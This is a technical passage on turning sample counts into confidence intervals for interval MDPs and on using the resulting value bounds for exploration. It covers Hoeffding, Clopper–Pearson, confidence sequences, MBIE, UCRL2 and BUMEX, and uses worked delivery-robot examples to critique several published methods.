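The bounds on values and Q-functions are only as reliable as the intervals used to compute them. An interval learned from data is usually the observed frequency of a transition plus or minus a margin. The margins must be wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain their true transition probabilities at the same time.

### From counts to intervals

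Suppose an agent has taken an action $N$ times in the same state and reached a certain next state $k$ times. If $N$ was fixed in advance and the outcomes are independent, each with the same probability $p$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|k/N-p|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to an error probability $\gamma$ and solving for $t$ gives the half-width of the interval:

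$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

With 100 samples and 95% confidence, the interval's half-width is about 0.136. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and a half-width of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

When a model has many transitions, 95% confidence in each interval leaves a high chance that at least one is wrong. For $m$ intervals, this chance is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep it at or below $\delta$, a designer can give each interval an error probability of $\gamma=\delta/m$, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. For 1,000 transitions and $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma$ is 0.00005, and 100 samples per action give a half-width of about 0.230. A half-width of 0.01 now takes about 53,000 samples per action. The number of transitions appears only inside a logarithm, so a thousand times as many transitions require less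 than three times as many samples of each action.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every $p$, so it allows for the worst case, $p=0.5$, where frequencies vary most. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution of the count instead. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more occurrences would have probability $\gamma/2$, and its upper end is the value at which $k$ or fewer would. For 100 runs of the delivery robot down the corridor, the 95% intervals for the probability of a fall are:

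| Falls in 100 runs | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.136 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.186 | 0.016 to 0.113 |
| 50 | 0.364 to 0.636 | 0.398 to 0.602 |

The difference is largest for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The robot's best route changed at a fall probability of 0.081. If 5% of runs end in a fall, showing that the probability is below this threshold takes about 1,920 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and about 320 with the Clopper–Pearson interval. Schnitzer and colleagues name the Clopper–Pearson interval as a suitable choice for learning interval MDPs, citing *What Are the Odds?* (2024).

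### From the intervals to the value bounds

The value bounds are correct whenever the true MDP belongs to the set, so they hold with at least the joint confidence of the intervals. The guarantee covers all policies at once, so the designer may choose a policy, such as the robust one, after looking at the data.

The converse is false, because a computed range can contain the true value even when some of the intervals are wrong. Suppose the robot's true probabilities on the short route are 0.80 for reaching the customer, 0.18 for returning to the dock and 0.02 for falling down the stairwell. The intervals in the earlier example have an upper bound of 0.15 for returning to the dock and a lower bound of 0.03 for falling, so two of the three are wrong. Always taking the short route is worth 8.59, which still lies within the computed range of 7.42 to 8.67 because the errors partly cancel. But the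 same model gives a range of 0.03 to 0.15 for the chance of a fall on the first attempt, which excludes the true probability of 0.02.

Correct value bounds in an experiment are weak evidence that the learned intervals contain the true transition probabilities. Errors in the intervals may cancel for one reward function but not for another, or they may occur only at states that the tested policy never visits.

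### Robust anytime learning

Intervals that must hold jointly can stay wide for a long time, and a robust policy computed from them may be needlessly cautious. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) proposes narrower intervals that give up the formal guarantee. The procedure repeatedly computes a robust policy, collects more runs and updates the intervals. The designer can stop it at any time and use the latest policy, together with its worst-case value in the current model.

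Each transition starts with a prior interval $[\ell,u]$ and a prior strength $n$, which works like a number of imagined earlier samples. After $k$ occurrences in $N$ new samples, the update is

$$\ell'=\frac{n\ell+k}{n+N},\qquad u'=\frac{nu+k}{n+N},\qquad n'=n+N.$$

With a prior interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and a strength of 10, five falls in 100 runs give an interval from 0.045 to 0.136.

The full method keeps a smaller and a larger strength for each transition, set to 5 and 10 at the start of the experiments. It normally uses the larger one. If any observed frequency for an action is below its current lower bound, the method updates all of the action's lower bounds with the smaller strength, which gives the new data more weight. It does the same for the upper bounds when a frequency exceeds its upper bound. An interval can widen if the data contradict only one end. For example, suppose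 an action succeeds with probability 0.5 to 0.6, with strengths of 5 and 100, and fails with probability 0.3 to 0.9. Two successes in ten attempts contradict the lower bound for success but no upper bound, so the interval for success becomes 0.30 to 0.56. For an action with two outcomes and the starting intervals of the experiments, a conflict always affects both ends, so the interval can move but never widens.

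These intervals converge to the true probabilities if the environment stays the same, but at any given time an interval may not contain the true value. When the data agree with the prior, the width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the typical sampling error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the method processes all the data in one batch, starting from the prior above. After 100 samples, the interval has about a 63% chance of containing the true value. After 10,000 samples, the chance is only about 7%, because the interval is 0.001 wide and the typical error is 0.005.

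A later paper by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), also notes that the learned model may not include the true MDP, although the model's bounds were tighter and remained correct in earlier tests. The paper's own comparison sets the prior strength to 0. The update formula then sets both ends of the interval to the observed frequency, so the interval becomes a single point after the first batch.

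### What the experiments found

Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six problems, including aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid and two betting games. They compared it with single-number estimates, Hoeffding intervals and a modified version of UCRL2, a learning algorithm that uses confidence sets to guide exploration. They repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured how well the robust policy performed in the true MDP and checked whether its predicted worst-case value was no higher than its actual performance.

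The method using the new intervals found an optimal policy first in every problem, though the one using Hoeffding intervals did about as well on two. One of those two was a 30-state chain in which the wrong action often sends the agent back to the start. All three interval methods temporarily chose wrong actions there. The methods using the new and Hoeffding intervals recovered after about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed about 100,000. Single-number estimates often predicted better performance than the policy achieved, but the interval methods were usually conservative.

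The results show that narrow intervals can lead to good policies early, but they do not establish the intervals' coverage, for the reason given above. The comparison with Hoeffding intervals also needs care because the paper's formula, as printed, divides the half-width by the number of transitions, which would make the intervals narrower as the model grows. The correct procedure divides the error probability by that number. The paper also centres these intervals on an estimate that includes prior counts, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the observed frequency.

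### Environments that change

Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume that the transition probability is constant. If it changes, they narrow around an average of the old and new values. Suppose the robot falls on 5% of 10,000 runs, and then a new floor raises the rate to 30%. After 1,000 more runs, the observed frequency is 0.073 and the 95% Hoeffding interval runs from 0.060 to 0.086, far below the current probability of 0.30.

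Suilen and colleagues handle such changes by capping the prior strength, so that old data gradually lose influence. In the following example, the interval before the change is 0.05 to 0.06 with a strength of 1,000, and exactly 30 of every 100 runs on the new floor end in a fall.

| Runs after the change | No cap | Strength capped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.073 to 0.082 | 0.217 to 0.220 |
| 200 | 0.092 to 0.100 | 0.272 to 0.273 |
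| 300 | 0.108 to 0.115 | 0.2907 to 0.2911 |

In the table, the capped interval approaches 0.30 quickly but never contains it. Its width shrinks to a third with each batch, so it soon behaves like a single estimate that follows recent data. The paper's chain experiment swapped the transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs, and only this method reached an optimal policy both before and after the change. It adapted faster with lower caps. The agent also had to keep trying actions that looked inferior, which made up 20% of its choices. The experiment left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities change.

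If a designer can bound how fast a transition probability changes, using only the most recent $W$ samples preserves a formal guarantee. If the probability changes by at most $v$ per sample, its average over this window differs from its current value by at most $v(W-1)/2$. Adding this amount to the Hoeffding half-width gives a valid interval for the current probability. With $v=0.00001$ and 95% confidence, the best window is about 2,600 samples and the total half-width is about 0.04. Including older data would not reduce it. No such bound is available for sudden changes of unknown size.

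### Transitions that nobody has seen

Suilen and colleagues assume that the designer knows the support, which data alone can't establish. After a hundred failed attempts at the stiff door, the success probability could still be 0 or a small positive number, so the chance of ever getting through could be 0 or 1. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) conclude that no finite amount of data can give a useful guarantee for such goals without further assumptions.

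If the designer knows that a transition is possible, the learner can replace a lower bound of 0 with a small positive number, which has to be below the true probability. If this number is 0.0001 and the true probability is 0.00005, the Hoeffding interval can't contain the true probability, however many samples the agent collects.

If the support is unknown, it is common to assume that every nonzero transition probability is at least $p_{\min}$. The learner first uses part of its allowed error probability to find the support. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, a possible transition remains unseen after $N$ samples with probability at most $0.99^N$. For one transition, 299 samples bring this below 5%. Keeping the probability of missing any of 1,000 transitions below 5% takes 986 samples of each action. The learner then assigns a probability of 0 to transitions it hasn't seen. If the assumption is wrong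 and a fall has a probability of 0.001, the learner will probably remove the fall from the model.

Knowledge of the system's dynamics can also help. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* contrasts two ways of turning a continuous system into an interval MDP. A method by Badings and colleagues, for known linear dynamics with unknown noise, gives a fixed support. A method by Nazeri and colleagues, for unknown nonlinear dynamics, can produce intervals that include 0, in which case verifying the model requires the more demanding methods for unstable interval MDPs.

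### Samples that depend on one another

An agent usually gathers data along runs, in which each state depends on the one before. The intervals can still be valid, because the outcome of an action in a given state does not depend on the earlier path. Repeated outcomes of the same action in the same state are therefore independent draws from one distribution.

The argument fails if the state omits something relevant. Suppose the robot makes ten runs a day for ten days, and the weather decides whether all or none of a day's runs end in a fall. The designer then has 100 runs but only ten independent observations, so the correct half-width at 95% confidence is 0.43 rather than 0.136. If the robot can observe the weather, adding it to the state makes the runs independent again. Otherwise, the designer can treat each day as one observation, if the days are independent.

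Merging states causes a different error. If one corridor tile has a fall probability of 0.04 and another has 0.07, a robot that spends 90% of its time on the safer tile will observe an average of 0.043. More data narrow the interval around this average, but a policy that mainly uses the other tile has a higher fall probability. The designer can avoid this error by estimating an interval for each tile before merging them, then using the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for the merged state.

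### Checking the intervals repeatedly

Many learners compute intervals, check whether the value bounds are close enough, and collect more data if they are not. A 95% interval contains the true transition probability with probability 95% at a sample size chosen in advance, but with repeated checks, the interval could miss it at any of them. If intervals miss exactly 5% of the time at each sample size, the chance of at least one miss in ten evenly spaced checks is about 19%.

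The problem is worse when the number of checks is unlimited. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for the usual intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, there are transition probabilities and error levels for which the interval is certain to miss the true probability at some sample size. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the error of an observed frequency exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt N$ infinitely often. They report that most earlier algorithms of this kind reuse the whole error budget at each check, which invalidates the algorithms' correctness proofs.

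A simple repair is to fix the schedule of checks in advance and divide the error budget among them. The division matters. If check number $i$ gets $6\delta/(\pi^2i^2)$, the shares add up to $\delta$, and the intervals keep narrowing. If each check gets half the share of the previous one, the shares also add up to $\delta$, but the budget runs out too fast for evenly spaced checks. The Hoeffding half-widths for one transition after 51,200 samples, with $\delta=0.05$, are:

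| Schedule | Share of check $i$ | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| One check, planned in advance | $\delta$ | 0.0060 |
| At 100, 200, 400 samples and so on | $6\delta/(\pi^2i^2)$ | 0.0093 |
| Every 100 samples | $6\delta/(\pi^2i^2)$ | 0.0128 |
| Every 100 samples | $\delta/2^i$ | 0.0592 |

In the last row, the half-width never falls below 0.0589, however many samples the agent collects.

### Data gathered by a learning policy

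A learner's choice of what to try next also depends on the data, so the number of samples for each action is partly random. Suppose a robot has a 0.10 probability of falling on each run through the corridor and avoids it for good after its first fall. Some robots fall on their first run and record a fall frequency of 1, while others fall only after thirty runs. The average recorded frequency over many such robots is about 0.26. An interval formula that assumes a fixed number of runs doesn't cover this case.

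A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with probability at least $1-\delta$ all contain the true value. It therefore remains valid however often the intervals are checked, even when the data determine how often the agent tries an action or when it stops. Kueffner and colleagues build several such sequences. One can be explained as a bet against each candidate value $q$ of a transition probability. An imagined gambler starts with a capital of 1. After each outcome, the capital is multiplied by the probability the gambler had assigned to that outcome and divided by the outcome's probability under $q$. If $q$ is the true value, the expected capital stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The 95% interval excludes every $q$ against which the capital exceeds 20.

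If the gambler initially treats all probabilities as equally likely and learns from the outcomes, the rule has a simple form. A value $q$ stays in the interval as long as

$$\binom{N}{k}q^k(1-q)^{N-k}\ge\frac{\delta}{N+1}.$$

Five falls in 100 runs give an interval from 0.007 to 0.160. This is wider than the Clopper–Pearson interval (0.016 to 0.113) but narrower than the Hoeffding interval (0 to 0.186), which is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

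Kueffner and colleagues also apply the test to the whole distribution over next states, which avoids splitting the error probability among those states. Another of their tests bounds the expected value of the next state directly, without estimating each transition probability. It suits a planner who needs correct value bounds rather than correct intervals. Their algorithm divides the error probability among state-action pairs only once, then updates the bounds as each sample arrives.

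They report that their program needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. They attribute the gain to the value test, the other confidence sequences and the closer combination of sampling and planning, so better intervals account for only part of it.

Known links between transitions can further reduce the data needed. In a second experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues used the current model to guide the sampling, and their methods based on shared parameters reached the same guaranteed value with up to ten times fewer runs than plain intervals. Because the sampling depends on earlier outcomes, fixed-sample intervals such as Clopper–Pearson do not by themselves justify the stated 99.9% confidence here. Replacing them with confidence sequences would fix this but make the intervals somewhat wider.

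## Using the bounds to decide what to explore

A learner that gathers its own data has to decide when to try an action whose value is still uncertain. Many algorithms take the action with the highest upper bound, a rule called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, also call it the Pangloss assumption, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

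At the delivery robot's dock, the optimal Q-value of the short route lies between 7.48 and 8.67, and the long route is worth exactly 8.10. An agent that acts on the upper bounds takes the short route. If the corridor floor is good, the robot earns more than 8.10. If the floor is bad, the recorded falls lower the upper bound to below 8.10, and the agent switches to the long route. An agent that acts on the lower bounds takes the long route from the start. It then collects no data about the corridor, so it never finds out whether the short route is better.

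### High reward or useful data

Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that takes the action with the highest upper bound, and let $\tilde p$ be the distribution that nature picks for that action in the optimistic update. The upper bound satisfies $\overline V(s)=r+\gamma\,\tilde p\cdot\overline V$, while the policy's actual value satisfies $V^{\tilde\pi}(s)=r+\gamma\,p\cdot V^{\tilde\pi}$ with the true distribution $p$. Subtracting gives

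$$\overline V(s)-V^{\tilde\pi}(s)=\gamma\,(\tilde p-p)\cdot\overline V+\gamma\,p\cdot\big(\overline V-V^{\tilde\pi}\big).$$

The last term contains the same gap one step later, so we can expand it again and again. The optimal value is at most $\overline V(s)$, and therefore

$$V^*(s)-V^{\tilde\pi}(s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\,(\tilde p_t-p_t)\cdot\overline V\Big],$$

where the expectation covers the states that the agent really visits. The reward lost by being optimistic is at most the discounted sum of the model's errors along the agent's own path.

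For the robot on a floor with a fall probability of 0.05, the optimistic value is 8.67 and the actual value is 8.41. The gap of 0.26 is the error of 0.24 per visit to the dock multiplied by the average of 1.10 discounted visits.

If the loss is large, the agent will soon visit actions for which the optimistic distribution is far from the true one. Both distributions lie within the same intervals, so those intervals must be wide, and new samples will narrow them. The argument holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities, because otherwise $\overline V$ could be below the optimal value. The intervals must also shrink with data. If they were fixed, the robot's upper bound would stay at 8.67, and the agent would keep taking the short route however often it fell.

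### Model-based interval estimation

The rule comes from a simpler problem, a row of slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Interval estimation computes a confidence interval for each machine's average payoff and plays the machine with the highest upper end. Wiering and Schmidhuber extended the idea to MDPs in 1998, but their intervals had no firm statistical basis. Strehl and Littman introduced better-founded intervals in 2004, and in 2005 they gave the first proof that model-based interval estimation (MBIE) learns efficiently. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) is a longer version of the 2005 paper that corrected errors in the preliminary analysis and added a simpler variant of MBIE.

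With rewards between 0 and 1, MBIE repeats these steps:

1. For each state and action, compute the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state from the $n$ samples so far.
2. Put a Hoeffding interval around the average reward, and collect all next-state distributions whose total distance from the observed frequencies is at most
$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big[\ln(2^{|S|}-2)-\ln\delta_T\big]}{n}},$$
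where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta_T$ is the permitted error probability.
3. Solve the optimistic Bellman equation over these sets, giving any untried action the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Take the action with the highest Q-value in the current state, and add the result to the data.

Nature's choice in step 3 is easy to compute. If the permitted distance is $d$, nature adds $d/2$ to the probability of the best next state and removes the same amount from the worst ones. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 4 and 0 and have estimated probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With $d=0.2$ the optimistic distribution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which raises the expected value from 5.2 to 6.2.

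The agent recomputes its sets after every step, and each new set could exclude the true transition probabilities. To limit the total probability of such an error, Strehl and Littman in 2005 gave the sets after the $n$-th sample a share of the error budget proportional to $1/n^2$. In 2008 they used only the first $m$ samples of each action, which limits the number of sets, although a very large or infinite $m$ worked better in their experiments.

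The simpler variant, MBIE-EB, plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$ to the reward of each action, so ordinary value iteration is enough. Strehl and Littman suspect that it learns a little more slowly but needs less computation. For 12 state-action pairs, $m=1000$, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error probability of 0.05, the $\beta$ in their proof is about 25.6, so the bonus exceeds the largest possible reward until an action has about 650 samples.

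### How many bad steps MBIE can take

The guarantee for both versions concerns the number of time steps at which the agent's policy is worse than the best policy by more than $\varepsilon$, measured from the state where the agent then is. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this number is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Algorithms with a polynomial bound of this kind are called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct".

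The proof shows that the agent either earns near-optimal reward or has a good chance of collecting useful data, and it bounds how often the second case can occur. A state-action pair is known once it has $m$ samples, where $m$ is about $|S|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$, enough to make its model accurate. The proof looks at the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is about $1/(1-\gamma)$, because later rewards hardly matter. If the agent has only a small chance of meeting an unknown pair within these steps, its model is accurate along almost every path it may follow. Its actual value is then close to the optimistic value, which is at least the optimum. Otherwise, the chance of meeting an unknown pair is at least of the order of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. There are $|S||A|$ pairs to learn with $m$ samples each, so this can happen only about $m|S||A|H/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ times. Substituting $m$ and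 $H$ gives the bound.

The bound is useful mainly for showing how the number of bad steps grows. With six states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and values from 0 to 10, it allows 72 million bad steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman cite grows as $|S||A|/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$, which is 120 in this example. The upper bound is no better than the one for R-max, an earlier algorithm that updates its model a fixed number of times and ignores most of the samples in between. But Strehl and Littman show that MBIE provably does better on some problems. When one slot machine pays much more than the others, MBIE stops trying the poor machines early, while R-max tries every machine equally often before choosing.

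The guarantee puts no limit on when the bad steps happen. Some part of the state space may take a million steps to reach, and any learner will make mistakes there. The agent also might not know that its policy has become good.

### UCRL2 and the diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, apply optimism to the long-run average reward. They measure regret, the difference between the reward an optimal policy would collect in $T$ steps and the reward the learner collects. Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in episodes:

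1. At the start of an episode, build confidence sets for the rewards and next-state distributions from all data so far.
2. Find a policy and a model in the sets that together have a nearly maximal average reward, using a version of value iteration in which nature helps the agent.
3. Follow this policy without changes until the number of samples for some state and action has doubled since the episode began, or until an action without earlier samples has its first. Then start a new episode.

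Doubling limits the number of episodes to roughly $|S||A|\log T$. An agent that changed its policy after every step could move back and forth between two distant states without reaching either.

The regret bound depends on the diameter $D$ of the MDP. For any two states, some policy moves from the first to the second in at most $D$ steps on average. With $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, UCRL2's regret after $T$ steps is at most on the order of $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

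A rough calculation explains the upper bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the relative values of two states in the optimistic model differ by at most about $D$, since the agent could move from the worse state to the better one in about $D$ steps. After $n$ samples of an action, the total error in its estimated next-state distribution is about $\sqrt{S/n}$, so a step that uses the action can lose up to about $D\sqrt{S/n}$ in reward. Adding this up over $N$ visits gives about $2D\sqrt{SN}$. The sum over all $SA$ state-action pairs is largest when each has $T/(SA)$ visits, which gives $2DS\sqrt{AT}$.

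For ten states, four actions and a diameter of 20, the bound is $400\sqrt T$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. It exceeds $T$ until 160,000 steps and guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after 16 million steps.

| | MBIE | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Discounted reward | Long-run average reward |
| New plan | After every step that adds data | When a sample count has doubled |
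| What the theorem limits | Number of steps with a poor policy | Total reward lost |
| Requirement on the MDP | Finite states and actions | Also a finite diameter |

### Total deviation or separate intervals

Both algorithms bound the total deviation of each next-state distribution from its estimate, rather than bounding each transition probability separately, so they plan in an $L_1$-MDP and not an interval MDP. Strehl and Littman describe the two planning problems as strongly related, but say that their sample-complexity bounds require the total distance.

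In the earlier example with ten next states, intervals gave nature far more freedom than a distance bound with the same margin. The difference remains when both are computed from data. If each of the ten states occurs in 10% of 1,000 samples, then at a joint confidence of 95% MBIE's distance bound lets nature move a total probability of 0.07, while Hoeffding intervals let it move 0.27 and Clopper–Pearson intervals about 0.12.

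Separate intervals have an advantage when the designer knows which transitions are impossible. MBIE's optimistic distribution adds probability to the best next state in the whole model. From the dock, that could be a room with no door to the dock. An upper bound of 0 on that transition rules it out before the robot's first run.

### Exploring with bounds known in advance

Van Hulst and colleagues assume that the designer has, in advance, a set of models that certainly contains the true one, and they use the resulting Q-bounds to guide Q-learning. They presented their practical algorithm for interval MDPs, BUMEX (Bounded Uncertainty Model-based Exploration), at a control conference in December 2025.

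BUMEX computes the Q-bounds once, fills the Q-table with values between them, and then runs Q-learning. With probability $\epsilon$ it explores, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry in the Q-table. Standard $\epsilon$-greedy learning explores by choosing among all actions with equal probability. BUMEX gives each action a weight that depends on its bounds, and draws an action with probability proportional to the weight:

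| Bounds of action $a$ in state $s$ | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lower bound at least as high as every other action's upper bound | $\xi>0$ |
| Bounds differ, and the upper bound exceeds $\underline V(s)$ | $\beta(s,a)>0$ |
| Bounds are equal, and the upper bound is at most $\underline V(s)$ | $0$ |
| Bounds differ, and the upper bound is at most $\underline V(s)$ | $\zeta\ge 0$ |

Here $\underline V(s)$ is the highest lower bound of any action in state $s$. The first row applies whenever its condition holds, so an action proved optimal keeps a positive weight. The second row covers actions that might improve on the best guaranteed value, and the other two cover actions that appear to offer no improvement. The published rule has a fifth case for an action with equal bounds above $\underline V(s)$, but no such action can exist because $\underline V(s)$ is at least as high as every lower bound.

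For $\beta$, van Hulst and colleagues borrow from Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which experiment to run next. They treat the unknown Q-value as uniformly distributed between its bounds. The probability that it exceeds $\underline V(s)$ is

$$\frac{\overline Q(s,a)-\underline V(s)}{\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)},$$

and the expected amount by which it does so, counting a shortfall as zero, is

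$$\frac{\big(\overline Q(s,a)-\underline V(s)\big)^2}{2\,\big(\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)\big)}.$$

The two formulas can favour different actions. For the three actions from the earlier example, with $\underline V(s)=5$ and $\zeta=0$, they give these chances of being explored:

| Q-interval | Share by probability of improvement | Share by expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.24 to 7.48 | 43% | 79% |
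| 5 to 5.5 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 to 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The second action is worth at least 5 but can exceed 5 only slightly. The first may fall short, but it may also gain up to 2.48. The experiments use expected improvement. The intervals contain no information about which values are more likely, so the uniform distribution is only a heuristic. It affects how fast the agent learns, but pruning doesn't depend on it.

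Unlike MBIE's bonus, these weights don't fall as an action collects samples. If BUMEX never recomputes its bounds, it gives the first action 79% of its exploration in that state for the whole run. Only the Q-table and the falling $\epsilon$ reflect what the agent has learned.

### When the exploration rule finds the optimal policy

If the bounds enclose the optimal Q-function, an action whose upper bound is below $\underline V(s)$ can't be optimal, so Q-learning can prune it and doesn't need data on it. Van Hulst and colleagues use this to prove that the greedy policy converges to the optimal one with probability 1. They assume that the agent visits every state infinitely often and that the step sizes meet the usual two conditions. The Q-values of pruned actions may stay wrong, but this doesn't affect the greedy policy because it doesn't use them.

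The published formulas can leave the best action unexplored, a gap that the paper does not discuss. The third row of the table gives weight zero to any action whose lower and upper bounds both equal $\underline V(s)$, even though that action may be the best one. For example, an action known to be worth 5 gets no exploration when the alternative is worth between 3 and 7. The same happens to the robot's long route, which is worth exactly 8.10, while the short route is worth between 7.48 and 8.67. According to the proof, the agent updates every potentially optimal action infinitely often, but the exploring policy never chooses the long route. If the Q-table starts with zeros, as is often the case, and the floor is as bad as the intervals permit, the long route's entry stays at 0 while the short route's converges to 7.42, so the agent settles on the worse route.

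Starting the Q-table within the bounds, as BUMEX does, sets the long route's entry to 8.10 and avoids this error. The theorem should list this starting point as a condition. It is not always enough, because BUMEX's greedy steps can change an entry that was correct. Suppose the action worth 5 leads to outcomes worth 0 and 10 with equal probability, and the other action is worth 4. With the step size of 0.05 used in one experiment, five bad outcomes in a row lower the entry from 5 to 3.87. The agent then prefers the other action, and its exploration never returns to the better one. BUMEX moves entries back inside the bounds only when it recomputes the bounds. Moving them back after every update would keep the entry at 5.

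### Adding data to the bounds

Bounds from prior knowledge alone stay as wide as that knowledge leaves them. Van Hulst and colleagues narrow them by adding a penalty to nature's choice. In the pessimistic update, nature picks the distribution that minimises

$$p\cdot\underline V+\lambda\,d(p,\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ contains the observed frequencies, $d$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ grows with the number of samples. In the optimistic update nature maximises $p\cdot\overline V-\lambda\,d(p,\hat p)$. The update then uses the chosen distribution without the penalty. When $\lambda$ is small, nature can use the whole interval, and as $\lambda$ grows it has to stay close to the data. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

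$$d(p,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')},$$

which makes the problem convex and therefore tractable. Rewards are deterministic in this model, so one observation fixes the reward of an action. BUMEX repeats the whole computation every $L$ episodes.

If the agent samples every action in every state infinitely often, the observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities and both bounds converge to the optimal Q-function $Q^*$. Van Hulst and colleagues point out that before then, the bounds are not guaranteed to enclose $Q^*$. The guarantee holds only without the penalty, or with an infinite penalty and observed frequencies that equal the true probabilities.

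The errors can be frequent. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 1 with a true probability of 0.5, and otherwise to one worth 0, and the interval for that probability is 0 to 1. With the paper's experimental constants and a model of 16 states and four actions, its formula for $\lambda$ gives $\lambda\approx 0.55\sqrt n$ after $n$ samples. Two successes in ten samples then produce a range from 0.12 to 0.31 for the success probability, which excludes 0.5. Across all possible results of ten samples, the range misses the true probability 34% of the time, although the constant that van Hulst and colleagues call the confidence parameter is 0.05. More data don't help, because the range and the typical sampling error both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The miss rate also depends on the units of reward. If success is worth 0.5 instead of 1, the range is about half as wide and misses about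 65% of the time in the long run.

A wrong bound can end the search for the best action. Suppose a second action reaches the same outcome with a known probability of 0.4. After two successes in ten tries, the first action's upper limit is 0.31, and the rule treats the second as proved optimal. The first action now has weight $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is positive, the agent will eventually try it again and the bounds can recover, but if $\zeta=0$, the agent never will. The theorem for the regularised bounds therefore requires $\zeta>0$. Van Hulst and colleagues warn that pruning with $\zeta=0$ may be too aggressive once data affect the bounds, yet all their experiments use $\zeta=0$, so the theorem doesn't cover the regularised runs.

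### How one observation can erase the uncertainty

The divergence in the published formula is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a next state not yet observed. Suppose an agent on slippery ice tries an action once and slides into a hole worth 0. The action can lead to three cells, each with a probability interval from 0 to 1. The observed frequency of the hole is 1, so any distribution that gives another cell positive probability has an infinite penalty. Both updates must therefore assign probability 1 to the hole, and both Q-bounds become 0.

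The action now has equal bounds and falls under the third row of the table, where the weight is zero for any $\zeta$. If some other action has a positive value, the agent never tries this one again, even if it is the best. The theorem for the regularised bounds fails in this case even with $\zeta>0$, because its proof relies on the assumption that the agent knows the value when the bounds are equal.

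The formula also fails when the intervals exclude zero. Every outcome of the robot's short route has a positive lower bound, so after one run, every allowed distribution gives some probability to an outcome not yet observed. Every choice therefore has an infinite penalty, and the minimum doesn't exist.

The agent has usually tried common actions several times before BUMEX recomputes the bounds (every 100 or 200 episodes in the experiments), so the danger of an infinite penalty is greatest in cells the agent rarely reaches. The paper doesn't describe any smoothing of the frequencies, but adding a small imagined count to every possible next state would keep the penalty finite. Swapping $p$ and $\hat p$ in the divergence would also work, as long as $p$ gives some probability to everything the agent has observed.

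### Convergence in finite time

Van Hulst and colleagues also describe a case in which learning ends after finitely many steps. Each action must either have exactly known transition probabilities or lead to a single next state with certainty, and rewards must be deterministic. After sampling a deterministic action once, the algorithm sets $\lambda$ to infinity and relies on the data alone, which is correct here because one sample reveals the only possible transition. The regularised bounds remain valid, and the agent can safely prune actions.

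In a maze with 25 cells and four moves per cell, 100 informative samples are enough to remove all uncertainty. The lemma doesn't bound how long the agent needs to collect them, and it assumes that the agent visits every state infinitely often, for instance because episodes start in random states. The designer must also know in advance which transitions are deterministic. If the floor were slippery and moves had random outcomes, the agent would wrongly treat the first outcome it saw for each move as certain.

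### The experiments

The experiments compare two versions of BUMEX, one that computes the bounds once and one that recomputes them as it collects data, with $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learning, Q-learning with an upper-confidence bonus, UCRL2 and posterior sampling. Posterior sampling draws a model at random from a Bayesian distribution and acts optimally in it. The curves show the median and the middle half of 100 runs for each method, but there is no table of exact gains.

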